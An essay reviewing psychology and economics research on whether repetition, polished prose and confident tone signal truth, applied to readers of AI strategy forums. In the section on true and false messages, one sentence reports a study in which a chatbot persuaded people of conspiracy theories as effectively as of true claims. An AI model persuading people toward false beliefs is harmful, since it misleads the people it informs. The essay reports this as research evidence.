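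Nobody knows what share of the claims in AI strategy writing are true. Reber and Unkelbach name advertising and political campaigns as exceptions to their argument, because people in those fields repeat falsehoods on purpose. They also doubt that it applies to opinions with no clear external test, such as "monarchy is a good form of government", which may seem more obvious to someone who lives in a monarchy. The claim that a delay would do more good than harm is more like the opinion about monarchy than a claim about the height of the pyramid. Regular readers of a forum may find its usual conclusions easy to take in because they see them every week, and readers of a rival forum may find the opposite conclusions just as easy.

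People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. Unkelbach trained participants on statements they knew to be true or false, and made the false ones easier to read. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to believe statements that were hard to read. Readers of AI strategy seldom find out which claims are true, so they may keep trusting what is easy to read, a habit that works for simple facts such as the names of capital cities.

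How easy a text is to read may also depend on what the reader already believes. In the experiments in *Truth feels easy*, participants found true statements easier to read than false ones only when they knew which were which. If the same holds for longer texts, people who already accept an AI essay's conclusion may find the essay easier to read, and they should not count that ease as further evidence for the conclusion.

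### Repetition from a source that is usually right

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024) uses a model of a listener who hears a series of statements from one source to explain why repetition might be informative. How far the listener should believe a statement depends on how plausible it was initially, how often the source has made it, and how credible the source is, meaning how strongly it favours true statements over false ones.

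In a simplified version, each time a source speaks, it is three times as likely to make any given true statement as any given false one. A listener who starts with even odds should put the probability at 75% after hearing a statement once and at 90% after hearing it twice. If the source favours falsehoods by the same margin, the probability should fall to 25% and then 10%. Repetition helps only if the source sometimes makes mistakes, because a listener could be certain after hearing an infallible source once.

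*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* tested the prediction about bad sources in an online experiment with 4,947 people. It reports that repetition raised belief much less among people who saw mostly false news headlines than among people who saw mostly true ones, and that most people in the first group showed no such increase. They could presumably tell that many of the headlines were false, whereas a reader new to AI strategy may not notice that a source is usually wrong.

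Other evidence on whether people adapt in this way is mixed. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* supports the idea that people learn what repetition means from their surroundings, since a general liking for familiar things would not make repeated information seem more fake. But in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found the truth effect whether the context contained a lot of advertising or little, even though advertisers are an obviously untrustworthy source. The effect disappeared when people focused on whether the statements were accurate.

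The simplified calculation also treats each repetition as independent evidence. If twenty posts give the same date for the arrival of some AI capability because their authors all read the same forecast, the later posts make the date feel more familiar but add no evidence beyond the first.

### Graham's case for writing that sounds good

Good prose, like repetition, makes a claim easier to take in. Paul Graham (2025), an essayist and startup investor, argued in *Good Writing* that an essay that sounds good is more likely to be right. By "right" he means that the ideas are true and that the writer draws the conclusions that matter most and explores each in appropriate detail.

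In "Good Writing", Paul Graham argues from his experience of revising that writing that sounds good is more likely to be right. While laying out his first book, he sometimes had to shorten a section by a line to fit the page, and he always liked the new version better. He compares this to shaking a bin of objects, which settle more tightly even though the shakes are arbitrary, because gravity keeps them from moving apart. Similarly, he argues, a writer who has to redo an awkward sentence will not accept a less true version, so any change in the ideas will be an improvement. He adds that good prose makes errors easier for the author to catch while rereading, which he may do 50 or 100 times for some passages.

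Graham limits the claim to writing that people use to develop their ideas. A scientist who writes up an experiment may have good ideas and bad prose, because most of the thinking went into the experiment. By that standard, the argument applies more to a strategic essay on the Alignment Forum than to a technical report there.

Graham concedes that a skilled liar can write something beautiful but false by reasoning well from a false premise. For example, if the number of jobs in a country were fixed, immigrants would be taking jobs from people already there. He concludes that writing that sounds good is more likely to be internally consistent, and that consistency and truth converge if the writer is honest.

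The concession should also cover honest writers, who can start from false premises too. An essay might argue carefully that a six-month delay would help, assuming that no rival developer could catch up in that time. If that assumption is wrong, polishing the sentences is unlikely to expose it. The bin analogy has the same weakness. Gravity acts on every object in the bin, but a writer rejects a false sentence only if they can tell it is false, which is much harder for a claim about rival developers than for a childhood memory.

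Revising for sound also takes time the author could spend checking facts, and it may tempt an author to cut a "probably" that spoils the rhythm. Graham says he never has to choose between the sentence that sounds best and the one that expresses the idea best. He is one accomplished essayist describing his own work, and he had no independent way to score his ideas. Still, his account makes it plausible that revision helps authors find contradictions and gaps.

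### What happens when polish becomes cheap

Even if Graham is right about how careful writers work, to judge an analysis by its polish a reader needs to know how often unsound analyses are polished too. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of every 100 analyses are sound, and that 60% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones are polished. Then 18 sound and 21 unsound analyses are polished, so a polished analysis has a 46% chance (18/39) of being sound. If polish becomes easier to produce, so that 90% of sound analyses and 80% of unsound ones have it, the chance drops to 33% (27/83).

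| Per 100 analyses | Polish is hard | Polish is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 18 | 27 |
| Sound and unpolished | 12 | 3 |
| Unsound and polished | 21 | 56 |
| Unsound and unpolished | 49 | 14 |
| Chance that a polished piece is sound | 46% | 33% |
| Chance that an unpolished piece is sound | 20% | 18% |

A reader who knew nothing about a piece would give it a 30% chance of being sound. Polish that is easy to produce raises that estimate by only about three points, and even when polish is hard to produce, most polished pieces are unsound. From a 30% starting point, polish would have to be more than 2.3 times as common among sound pieces as among unsound ones for a polished piece to be more likely sound than not.

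Bad prose is about as strong a warning as before, since the chance that an unpolished piece is sound has fallen from 20% to 18%. But only 17 pieces in 100 are now unpolished, down from 61, so readers can use the warning less often.

Biologists study a similar problem in animal displays. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a model in which males of high and low quality can both display to females, but displaying harms low-quality males more. Because of this difference, a stable pattern can evolve in which only high-quality males display and females can rely on the display. The model also has a mixed pattern in which low-quality males sometimes display, so the display is only partly informative.

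If Graham is right, polished prose used to be some evidence of clear thinking, because a confused author had to sort out the confusion before the prose would flow. This took more work than polishing ideas the author had already thought through. A language model can now polish either kind of draft with little effort from the author. The result may be just as pleasant to read, but it is no longer evidence that the author went through the rereading and revising that Graham describes.

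### Why clumsy posts on a front page may be the best ones

The examples so far have covered everything people write, but most readers see only what reaches the front page. Suppose half of all analyses are sound, half are polished, and the two qualities are independent. Out of 100 analyses, 25 are both sound and polished, 25 are only sound, 25 are only polished, and 25 are neither. The front page shows the 75 that have at least one of the two qualities.

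All 25 unpolished posts on the front page are sound, because an unpolished post can only get there by being sound. Of the 50 polished posts, only 25 are sound. A reader who sees only the front page will therefore find unpolished posts more reliable than polished ones, even though style and soundness are unrelated in the full set. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

The reversal can occur even if polish is a sign of sound analysis. With the table's figures for hard polish, the same rule would admit 39 polished pieces, 46% of them sound, and 12 unpolished ones, all sound. Graham thinks clumsy writing usually has its ideas wrong too. Even if that is true of writing in general, a reader of the front page could be right to take the clumsy posts there more seriously.

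No real front page follows such a clean rule, though LessWrong's reasons for curating a post, which include being well written or being insightful, somewhat resemble it. If voters also admitted a fifth of the pieces with neither quality because they liked the conclusions, 25 of the 30 unpolished posts would be sound, or 83%. The effect also depends on voters recognising soundness at least some of the time. If they could not recognise it at all and admitted only polished pieces, there would be no unpolished posts to compare.

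Researchers who check only high-karma posts can be misled in the same way as readers. If they find that the best-written of these posts are the least accurate, the selection alone could have produced that pattern, so it doesn't show that good writing goes with bad analysis in general. The same problem affects comparisons of tone, since a hesitant post that reaches the front page probably had some other quality that won it votes.

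### Conditions for relying on each sign

Confidence should be most informative when an author knows more than the reader, would lose something by being wrong, and will soon find out whether they were right. A company insider's forecast for a specific date comes close to meeting these conditions, especially if readers can look up the insider's earlier forecasts. A grant applicant who is certain about the long-run effects of a law meets none of them, and readers would do better to ignore the tone and examine the reasons.

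Polished prose is better evidence that an argument is internally consistent than that its premises are true. It should be more informative for a new post than for one that voters have already selected, and more informative when the author revised the text personally. Clumsy prose should be weak evidence of poor thinking in a report of an experiment or an essay by someone writing in a second language, because the clumsiness may be unrelated to the quality of the thinking.

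A claim's familiarity should count as some evidence that it is true when several people have reached it independently and their earlier claims have mostly been right. Readers can't tell from familiarity alone whether those people worked independently, but links and citations can show this.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people each had a 55% chance of judging a claim correctly, and judged it independently, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. Karma votes are not verdicts on truth, and voters who can see the score are not independent, so a forum will gain less accuracy from having many voters. The theorem also works in reverse when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If a persuasive but mistaken post lowered each voter's chance to 45%, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time.

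## Experiments on easy reading and polished prose

Reber and Unkelbach argued that people are usually right to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested how much people do this, mostly by making the same content easier or harder to take in. Most of these experiments use single sentences of trivia. Far fewer use whole texts, and very few have asked experts to judge the same analysis in rough and in polished prose.

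### Repeated statements and readable colours

In a typical experiment on the truth effect, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". Later they see a list that mixes those statements with new ones, and rate how true each one is. The size of the effect is the difference between the average ratings of the repeated and new statements. In a well-designed experiment, researchers choose at random which statements each participant sees twice, so the repeated ones should be no truer than the rest.

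Researchers usually report the gap as d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. For example, if people rate statements from 1 to 6 with a standard deviation of 1 point, and repeated statements average 3.9 while new ones average 3.5, d is 0.4. Some researchers instead report g, which corrects d for being slightly too large in small samples. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

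Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied how easy statements were to read, without repeating them, by showing some in colours that stood out well from the background and others in colours that did not. Participants rated the legible statements as slightly truer. The effect was a d of about 0.13, or 54% against 50% by the same conversion. Later experiments on visual ease have produced values of d from about 0.1 to more than 1, with the largest in Unkelbach's experiment on trained participants.

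Repetition seems to have a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies published up to 2006 and put the effect near 0.5. Ye and colleagues analyzed 182 studies with 31,184 participants and first estimated a g of 0.57, which fell to 0.37 when they corrected for small-study effects. Small studies in this literature report larger effects than big ones, as would happen if researchers tended to publish a small study only when it worked. The correction models how the reported effect grows as studies get less precise to estimate what a perfectly precise study would show. The corrected figure is still clearly above zero (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

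None of this measures the quality of prose. A repeated statement is easier to take in because the reader has seen it before, and an author cannot produce that familiarity by writing a better sentence. Repetition is more like many forum posts making the same claim. The posts don't need to share any wording, since Ye and colleagues found no sign that the effect is weaker when the second statement repeats only the meaning of the first.

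The effect does depend on the kind of statement and on what people were doing when they first met it:

| Condition in Ye and colleagues' analysis | g | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinion-based claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| First time: just read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
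| First time: did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| First time: judged whether it was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |

Ye and colleagues suggest that repetition has a smaller effect on headlines because researchers did not always choose ambiguous ones, and because people may read social media posts more warily than trivia. Claims about AI strategy are more like the opinions in the table than like trivia, but twelve results are too few to tell whether repetition affects opinions especially strongly.

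### Knowledge, attention and wording

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition raised participants' truth ratings of statements even when they knew better. The researchers checked what participants knew partly by testing each of them after the experiment. They concluded that people sometimes judge a statement by how easy it is to process when they could have consulted their memory. Psychologists have not settled whether knowledge protects people, and *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reopened the question with a reanalysis and new experiments. Plausibility does seem to limit the effect, because repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable.

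Wanting to be right does not seem to help much either. Ye and colleagues cite work in which the effect persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a cue meant to motivate participants made no difference, even when they had relevant knowledge.

Judging a statement's truth on first reading helps much more, and it made the effect disappear in an experiment by Bell and colleagues. Participants read 60 statements about products with invented brand names, did ten simple sums, and then rated the truth of 120 statements, half of them new. The effect appeared among the 527 people who had only read the first list, but not among the 519 who had also rated the truth of each statement on it. Perhaps the second group sometimes remembered their earlier ratings and so relied less on how easy the statements were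 to read. The protection may not last, because in earlier work the effect returned when researchers waited a week before the final ratings.

A referee looking for mistakes in a post is doing something like the rating task. Someone who skims twenty posts is closer to the people who only read the list, and will probably see several of the same claims again the following week. That reader may not notice any effect, because people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgments of truth (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025).

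Hedging may matter too. Some experimenters put a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" before a statement the first time people saw it. Repetition then no longer raised the ratings, although Ye and colleagues had only ten such results. A writer who marks a weak claim as weak may therefore keep repetition from making it more credible, provided that people who quote the claim keep the hedge.

Experiments that vary wording test style more directly than those that vary repetition or colour, but their evidence is shakier. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) reported that statements seem truer when they rhyme. Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that trivia statements seem truer in concrete language than in abstract language. Henderson (2021), in *Dispelling illusions of truth*, tried to replicate the result on concrete wording in two preregistered experiments, with help from one of the original researchers.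 Neither showed an effect larger than the smallest she had decided would be of interest.

Henderson found that the repetition effect was robust, though it shrank as the gap between readings grew from a few minutes to a month. She concluded that there is reason to be sceptical of other truth effects that depend on subtle changes. Those presumably include the effect of a change of colour (d = 0.13).

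### Needlessly long words

Experiments on whole passages come closer to how people read an essay. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, asked whether long words make an author seem clever. Students apparently hope so, since 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

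In one experiment, Oppenheimer had 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English. Some read the original. Others read a version in which he had replaced every third noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and a third group read a version in which he had replaced all of them. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were, and Oppenheimer combined the two answers into a score from −7 to 7. The originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered excerpts −0.17, and the fully altered ones −2.1.

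A thesaurus can easily produce bad English, so the students may have been marking down misused words. Oppenheimer therefore tried the reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones just as mechanically. Readers' average rating of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale.

He also gave 39 students one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation rated the author 0.7 to 0.9 points more intelligent than those who read the harder one did. Half the students knew that Descartes had written it, and they rated him 1.6 to 1.8 points higher than students who thought the author was anonymous. The famous name therefore raised his ratings about twice as much as simpler wording did, and names could also affect how readers judge posts on a forum where every post carries its author's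 name.

Poor printing can also make a text hard to read. When Oppenheimer printed a good essay in an awkward typeface, readers' rating of the author's intelligence fell from 4.50 to 4.04. But when he used a printer that was low on toner, the rating rose from 4.0 to 5.0. He thinks readers noticed the faint print and overcorrected for it. By the same reasoning, readers who know that an author is writing in a second language might overcorrect for clumsy prose and rate the author too highly.

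The experiments are statistically weak. In two-sided tests, differences as large as those in the personal statement, Descartes and typeface experiments would occur about 9%, 6% and 10% of the time if wording and typeface had no effect. The dissertation abstract result is almost exactly at the conventional 5% threshold. The toner result is below 5%, but it comes from only 27 students. The results are mostly consistent with each other, which makes chance a less likely explanation for all of them together than for any one alone.

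The experiments measured how intelligent an author seemed, and nobody rated whether the text was true. Oppenheimer warned that experts might react differently, because they find their own field's jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. A post full of technical terms might impress an alignment researcher more than a plain version would, even though a newcomer would prefer the plain one.

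### Economics papers before and after editing

The closest test with expert readers comes from economics. *Writing matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2024) used 30 papers by 22 doctoral students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a total of about six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction. They were told not to change the content, and they lacked the training in economics to do so. The students then checked that their edited papers still meant the same thing.

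Eighteen writing experts and 30 economists judged the papers. Each received five papers in the original version and five in the edited version, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper. The economists all had doctorates and refereed for journals, and four were journal editors. None of them knew that some of the papers had been edited, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written, so the editing clearly worked. The economists rated the overall quality of the edited papers 0.20 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They said they were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference, up from about 59%, and they rated its chance of appearing in a good journal 4.1 points higher, up from 33%. They also said they were less likely to reject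 the edited papers without sending them to referees, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

An effect of 0.20 would move a typical paper from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But the estimate comes from only 30 papers, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.4. Feld and colleagues note that the gain in perceived publication chances is similar to a known effect of favouritism at one economics journal, where researchers who were once colleagues of the editor are 3.7 percentage points more likely to get past the editor's desk.

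The economists also rated the writing and saw much less improvement than the writing experts did, about 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.60. Their opinion of the research rose about as much as their opinion of the prose. They may have found the paper easier to read and attributed some of that ease to better economics, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out other explanations.

Editing raised the economists' quality ratings by 0.29 standard deviations for the 15 papers whose original versions the writing experts had rated worse, and by 0.12 for the 15 better-written papers. The smaller gain is not reliably different from zero, but the two gains are not reliably different from each other either. If the difference is real, authors gain more from fixing bad prose than from polishing decent prose.

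Besides making sentences easier to read, the editors were to remove unnecessary hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue", according to their guideline in the working paper *Writing Matters* (2023). The edited papers may therefore have sounded more confident, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of smoother prose. The guideline also required the abstract to give the research question, the method and the main findings. An economist with only a few minutes might have rated an edited paper higher because its contribution was easier to find.

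The higher ratings may therefore be justified. A hurried reader will underrate a good paper with a muddled introduction, and editing would bring the rating closer to what the paper deserves. A weak paper with a clear introduction might get too much credit, or its weakness might become obvious. Feld and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the economics was, so they could not tell whether the economists judged the papers more accurately after the editing. The experiment does show that experts can rate the same analysis differently because of how it is written.

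All three researchers have some stake in the result. Lines and Ross work for a company that helps organisations improve their writing, and Feld occasionally works as a freelance language editor. But they registered the experiment in advance and published the data.

An older experiment gave the opposite result. Armstrong (1980) rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the research when the writing was easier to read. Feld and colleagues point out that Armstrong used only four papers, changed one section of each, and was not a professional editor. They also think academics have come to like plain language more since then. The newer experiment deserves more weight, but Armstrong's suggests that experts in some fields may take hard-to-read writing as a sign of deeper research.

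### True and false messages

Style would be less of a worry if readers were drawn to the truth anyway. Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, tested this in four experiments with 4,607 participants. In two experiments, writers had to produce short messages that would persuade people of a claim, and in the other two, short messages that would get attention. Some writers had to use information they believed true, some had to use information they believed false, and the rest could choose freely. Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, explains that people wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote them in the other.

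A separate group of people then rated the messages. Readers found messages meant to be truthful more persuasive than messages meant to be false, and were more willing to share the truthful ones. False messages often left people believing the claim less than before. Persuasion depended mainly on how true a message seemed, while sharing depended mostly on positive emotion and on whether the message encouraged social contact. Upvoting a post is partly a way of sharing it, because it puts the post in front of more people, so karma may depend on emotion more than persuasion does.

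These results count against the idea that readers will believe anything that sounds good. But Fay and colleagues compared writers who were trying to tell the truth with writers who were not, and most people who are wrong about AI strategy are presumably sincere. An author who believes that a six-month delay would prevent a catastrophe would belong in the truthful group even if the belief was wrong. The messages were also short, and Setionago notes that the experiments did not examine repetition or the credibility of the source.

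Readers are good at telling true from false when somebody can check the claim. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). That is several times the effect of repetition on headlines, although the two figures come from different kinds of comparison. Fact-checkers had already identified the false stories as false, but nobody can yet fact-check most claims about what a law will do to AI development.

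True messages had less of an advantage in other experiments. In Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive* (2025), people recorded true and false video messages about news events and wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot could promote false beliefs as effectively as true ones, but it was much less effective at promoting false beliefs when instructed to use only accurate information.

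### Long arguments and specialist readers

The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper. That resembles the quick reading people do to decide whether a long post deserves a closer look, and probably the reading behind many votes. It is much less like the work of a specialist who spends an afternoon on the argument. The specialist has time to find the contribution in a badly organised post and the gap in the reasoning of a well-organised one, so editing should have less effect on their judgment, though no experiment here tested that.

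An economist can compare a paper's method with accepted standards, even in a few minutes. Specialists in AI strategy agree less about what makes an argument sound when the subject is, for example, the effects of a testing law. With little else to judge by, they may rely more on how well the argument is written. This is a guess, but it means that the effect in AI strategy could be larger than 0.20 as well as smaller.

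Many specialists also care which side wins. Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that people were worse at telling true news from false when the news suited their politics. This is mildly encouraging, but a headline makes one claim, while a long essay has many steps, and a reader who likes the conclusion may check fewer of them. Clear prose makes the steps easier to check, but it doesn't motivate readers to check them. Feld and colleagues mention an experiment by Freeling and others (2021) in which students who read better-written abstracts understood them better and felt more confident that they had understood. A polished essay may also increase both understanding and confidence, and it would be useful to know which increases more.

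Even a small effect can matter when few posts are selected. LessWrong's moderators curate about three of roughly 175 posts a week, or 1.7%. Suppose they picked the posts they rated highest, and their ratings followed a bell curve. If editing raised an average author's ratings by 0.20 standard deviations, as it did for the economics papers, the chance that one of the author's posts would be curated would rise from 1.7% to about 2.8%, an increase of over 60% with no change in the analysis.

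## Experiments on confident advisers

The experiment on edited economics papers could not separate the effect of smoother prose from that of a surer tone. Researchers who study advice have examined confidence more directly. In a typical experiment, people guess something that the experimenters can check, such as a stranger's weight or the score of a basketball game, with help from an adviser who sounds more or less sure. The experimenters can then see how much people trust the adviser and whether that trust was justified.

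### Pairs who win or lose together

Pulford and colleagues ran three experiments on people who wanted the same outcome, as Ava and Ben did. In the first, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a criminal from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated likeness of the criminal, which the partner could not see. On the trials that tested the heuristic, one student's likeness closely resembled one photograph and the other's resembled none. The pair had two minutes to talk before each student chose a face. Each student earned 40 pence if both chose the criminal, 20 pence if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

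In a pilot study, people who worked alone picked the criminal 73% of the time from a good likeness and 7% of the time from a poor one. After talking to a better-informed partner, students with a poor likeness picked the criminal 60% of the time. Their partners did so 66% of the time, slightly less than the 73% for people working alone from a good likeness, so a few of them probably gave up the right answer because of the conversation.

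The other two experiments used an easier task, in which students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One partner saw a third shape that made the answer fairly clear, while the other saw one midway in size between the first two.

| How the pair's discussion ended | Faces (56 students) | Shapes (82 students) | Shapes, in person or by text (78 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the option with strong evidence | 61% | 86% | 85% |
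| Both chose another option | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| They disagreed | 7% | 6% | 6% |

Pulford and colleagues counted the first row as persuasion by the better-informed partner and the second as persuasion by the less-informed partner. The 32% is probably too high an estimate of how often the less-informed partner persuaded the other, because some students with a good likeness misread it and argued for an innocent face themselves.

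In the third experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others typed messages from separate rooms. Pulford and colleagues expected typing to work less well, since it removes tone of voice and facial expression, but they found no significant difference. With only 39 pairs, they could have missed a modest one. Still, people can evidently convey their confidence in writing.

They may do it partly by answering quickly. The better-informed partner was the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials. Students who often suggested an answer first also tended to get their way, whether their evidence was strong or weak (a correlation of about 0.4 in both cases). Speaking first without suggesting an answer did not reliably help, and often meant the student wanted to know what the partner thought. Both partners saw their evidence at the same moment, so a quick answer was a sign of an easy judgment.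 On a forum, by contrast, the first person to post about a new AI model may have had early access to it or just done less checking.

In all three experiments, students with strong evidence reported more confidence than students with weak evidence, by 11 to 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They had no reason to bluff, because a student who talked a partner into the wrong answer lost money too. Pulford and colleagues did not test partners who were also competing with each other, which would be closer to the situation of an author who wants both a good outcome and a large readership.

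The experiments also varied the evidence rather than the students' confidence. A student with a good likeness could describe the matching ears and hair, and those details may have persuaded the partner more than a confident tone did.

### Two advisers who disagree only about the odds

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. Both advisers gave the chance that each of a series of stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them confidence affected how knowledgeable an adviser seemed. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone explained that people think a more confident adviser has been right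 more often, even when that isn't true.

The students saw how the stocks did, so they could have noticed the overconfidence. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why the students did not penalise it. They apparently earned nothing for choosing the better adviser, and they made no forecasts of their own. Both advisers also leaned the same way on every stock and were right about 18 of 24. They differed only in confidence, with the overconfident adviser saying 80% where the other said 65%.

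This makes overconfidence hard to spot. In a simplified example, one adviser says 75% every time, the other says 90%, and both lean the right way on 18 stocks out of 24. The second adviser comes closer to what happened on those 18 stocks and the first comes closer on the other six, so a student who just counted which adviser came closer each time would prefer the second, who is overconfident. But forecasters usually score probabilities by their average squared error, which penalizes confident misses heavily, and on that measure the first adviser does better, with about 0.19 against 0.21.

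The same could happen to a reader who checks two writers' forecasts about AI. If both usually favor the correct outcome, the writer who overstates the odds will look better on most questions, and the reader will notice the overstatement only by adding up the errors.

### When feedback is free, missing or for sale

Sah and colleagues varied advisers' confidence and accuracy separately. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants spread their guesses over 14 ten-pound bands, from 90 to 230 pounds, and accurate guesses earned them more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture then named one band and gave a confidence level, and participants could revise their estimates.

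Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. The confident ones were 95% sure on average and the hesitant ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the accurate advisers always named the right weight band, while the inaccurate ones always missed by two to four bands. Participants learned the person's real weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every adviser named the right band without giving a confidence level, and participants got no feedback.

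Participants then rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Confident advisers received higher average ratings than hesitant ones when they were accurate (4.00 versus 3.67), but lower ratings when they were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84).

Sah and colleagues also measured influence as the share of the distance that participants moved from their first estimate towards the advice, where 0 meant ignoring the advice and 1 meant adopting it completely. Accurate advisers averaged 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, while confidence made no reliable difference. So although confident advisers who had been wrong lost more credibility than hesitant advisers who had been wrong, there is no good evidence that they lost more influence.

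The second experiment had 377 participants and only five photographs. Some participants learned for free how accurate their adviser had been, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up a lottery ticket.

| Feedback on the adviser | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of hesitant advisers | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
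| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

Without feedback, participants followed inaccurate advisers as closely as accurate ones, and they rated confident advisers as more credible than hesitant ones. Sah and colleagues analysed each feedback group separately, so the evidence that confidence matters without feedback is stronger than the evidence that free feedback reduces this effect.

When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of participants with a hesitant adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards hesitant ones. Buyers moved about two thirds of the way towards either kind, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

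Declining to buy a ticket could be reasonable. A ticket cost half the maximum winnings for one photograph, and the feedback arrived only after participants had submitted their final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. But the price and timing were the same for both kinds of adviser, so a confident manner apparently made people less inclined to check. That would make an overconfident adviser less likely to be found out.

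Readers of AI strategy are mostly in the second and third groups. They will get no clear feedback on a causal claim such as the six-month delay. To check an author's forecasts for specific dates, they have to find the old posts, decide what a vague prediction meant and look up what happened. Sah and colleagues make the same point about political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague, full of conditions and impossible to check for a long time. AI models could make checking forecasts easier.

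The effect of confidence is probably smaller on a forum than in this experiment. Participants had only a photograph and one adviser, whom they believed to have better information, and the gap between 95% and 30% is very large. Forum readers can compare several authors and examine their reasons.

Readers who are new to the subject may be the most easily swayed by a confident tone. In *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, Wesson (2005) ran nine experiments in which speakers expressed confidence in everyday phrases rather than percentages. The less sure people were of their own answers, the more they relied on the speaker's confidence. Feedback on the speakers' performance reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. More confident speakers seemed more competent, but people liked speakers less if they were too confident. An author who sounds too confident could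 therefore get fewer votes on a forum where readers may vote for a post because they like it.

### Good reasons for a wrong answer

An author who turns out to be wrong may still have had good reasons to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella illustrate this with a witness who confidently identifies the passenger in a car. In one version the witness is wrong, but only because the passenger has an identical twin. In the other the witness is right, but camera footage shows that the passenger's back was turned the whole time, so the identification was a lucky guess.

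In the first experiment, people regained trust in a confident speaker who had been wrong when they learned that the speaker had strong evidence. In the second, they lost some trust in a confident speaker who had been right when they learned that the speaker's evidence was weak. People therefore seem to judge speakers both on whether they were right and on whether their evidence justified their confidence.

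This is encouraging for anyone judging claims that events will never settle, because readers can examine an author's evidence on the day of publication. Before the law passes, they can ask why an author is sure it will cause a six-month delay.

But people can easily see that a twin excuses a mistake and a turned back does not, whereas evidence about AI strategy is rarely so clear. The author might expect a six-month delay because drug companies took about that long to adapt to a similar rule, and specialists could disagree about whether drug companies are a useful comparison. If readers overrate the evidence because the author explains it well, they will also think the author's confidence is better justified than it is. If the prediction then fails, the author could keep their trust by persuading them that the mistake was reasonable at the time.

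### Authors who persuade themselves

An overconfident author may be sincere. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) tested whether people become overconfident because it helps them convince others. Participants took a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half then estimated their own score, with a reward for accuracy, before writing a short essay to convince readers that they had done well. The other half wrote the essay first. Participants learned about each task only when they reached it. Five other people read each essay and guessed the writer's score, and the most convincing writers earned up to $2 for each of two ratings.

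People who wrote the essay first overestimated their scores more than the other group did, although both groups had done about equally well on the test. They were by then being paid to be accurate, which suggests they believed their inflated estimates. Those who could choose ten of their answers to check tended to choose in a way that gave them flattering results. More confident participants were also better at convincing readers. Soldà and colleagues ran the experiment online and then repeated part of it in a laboratory.

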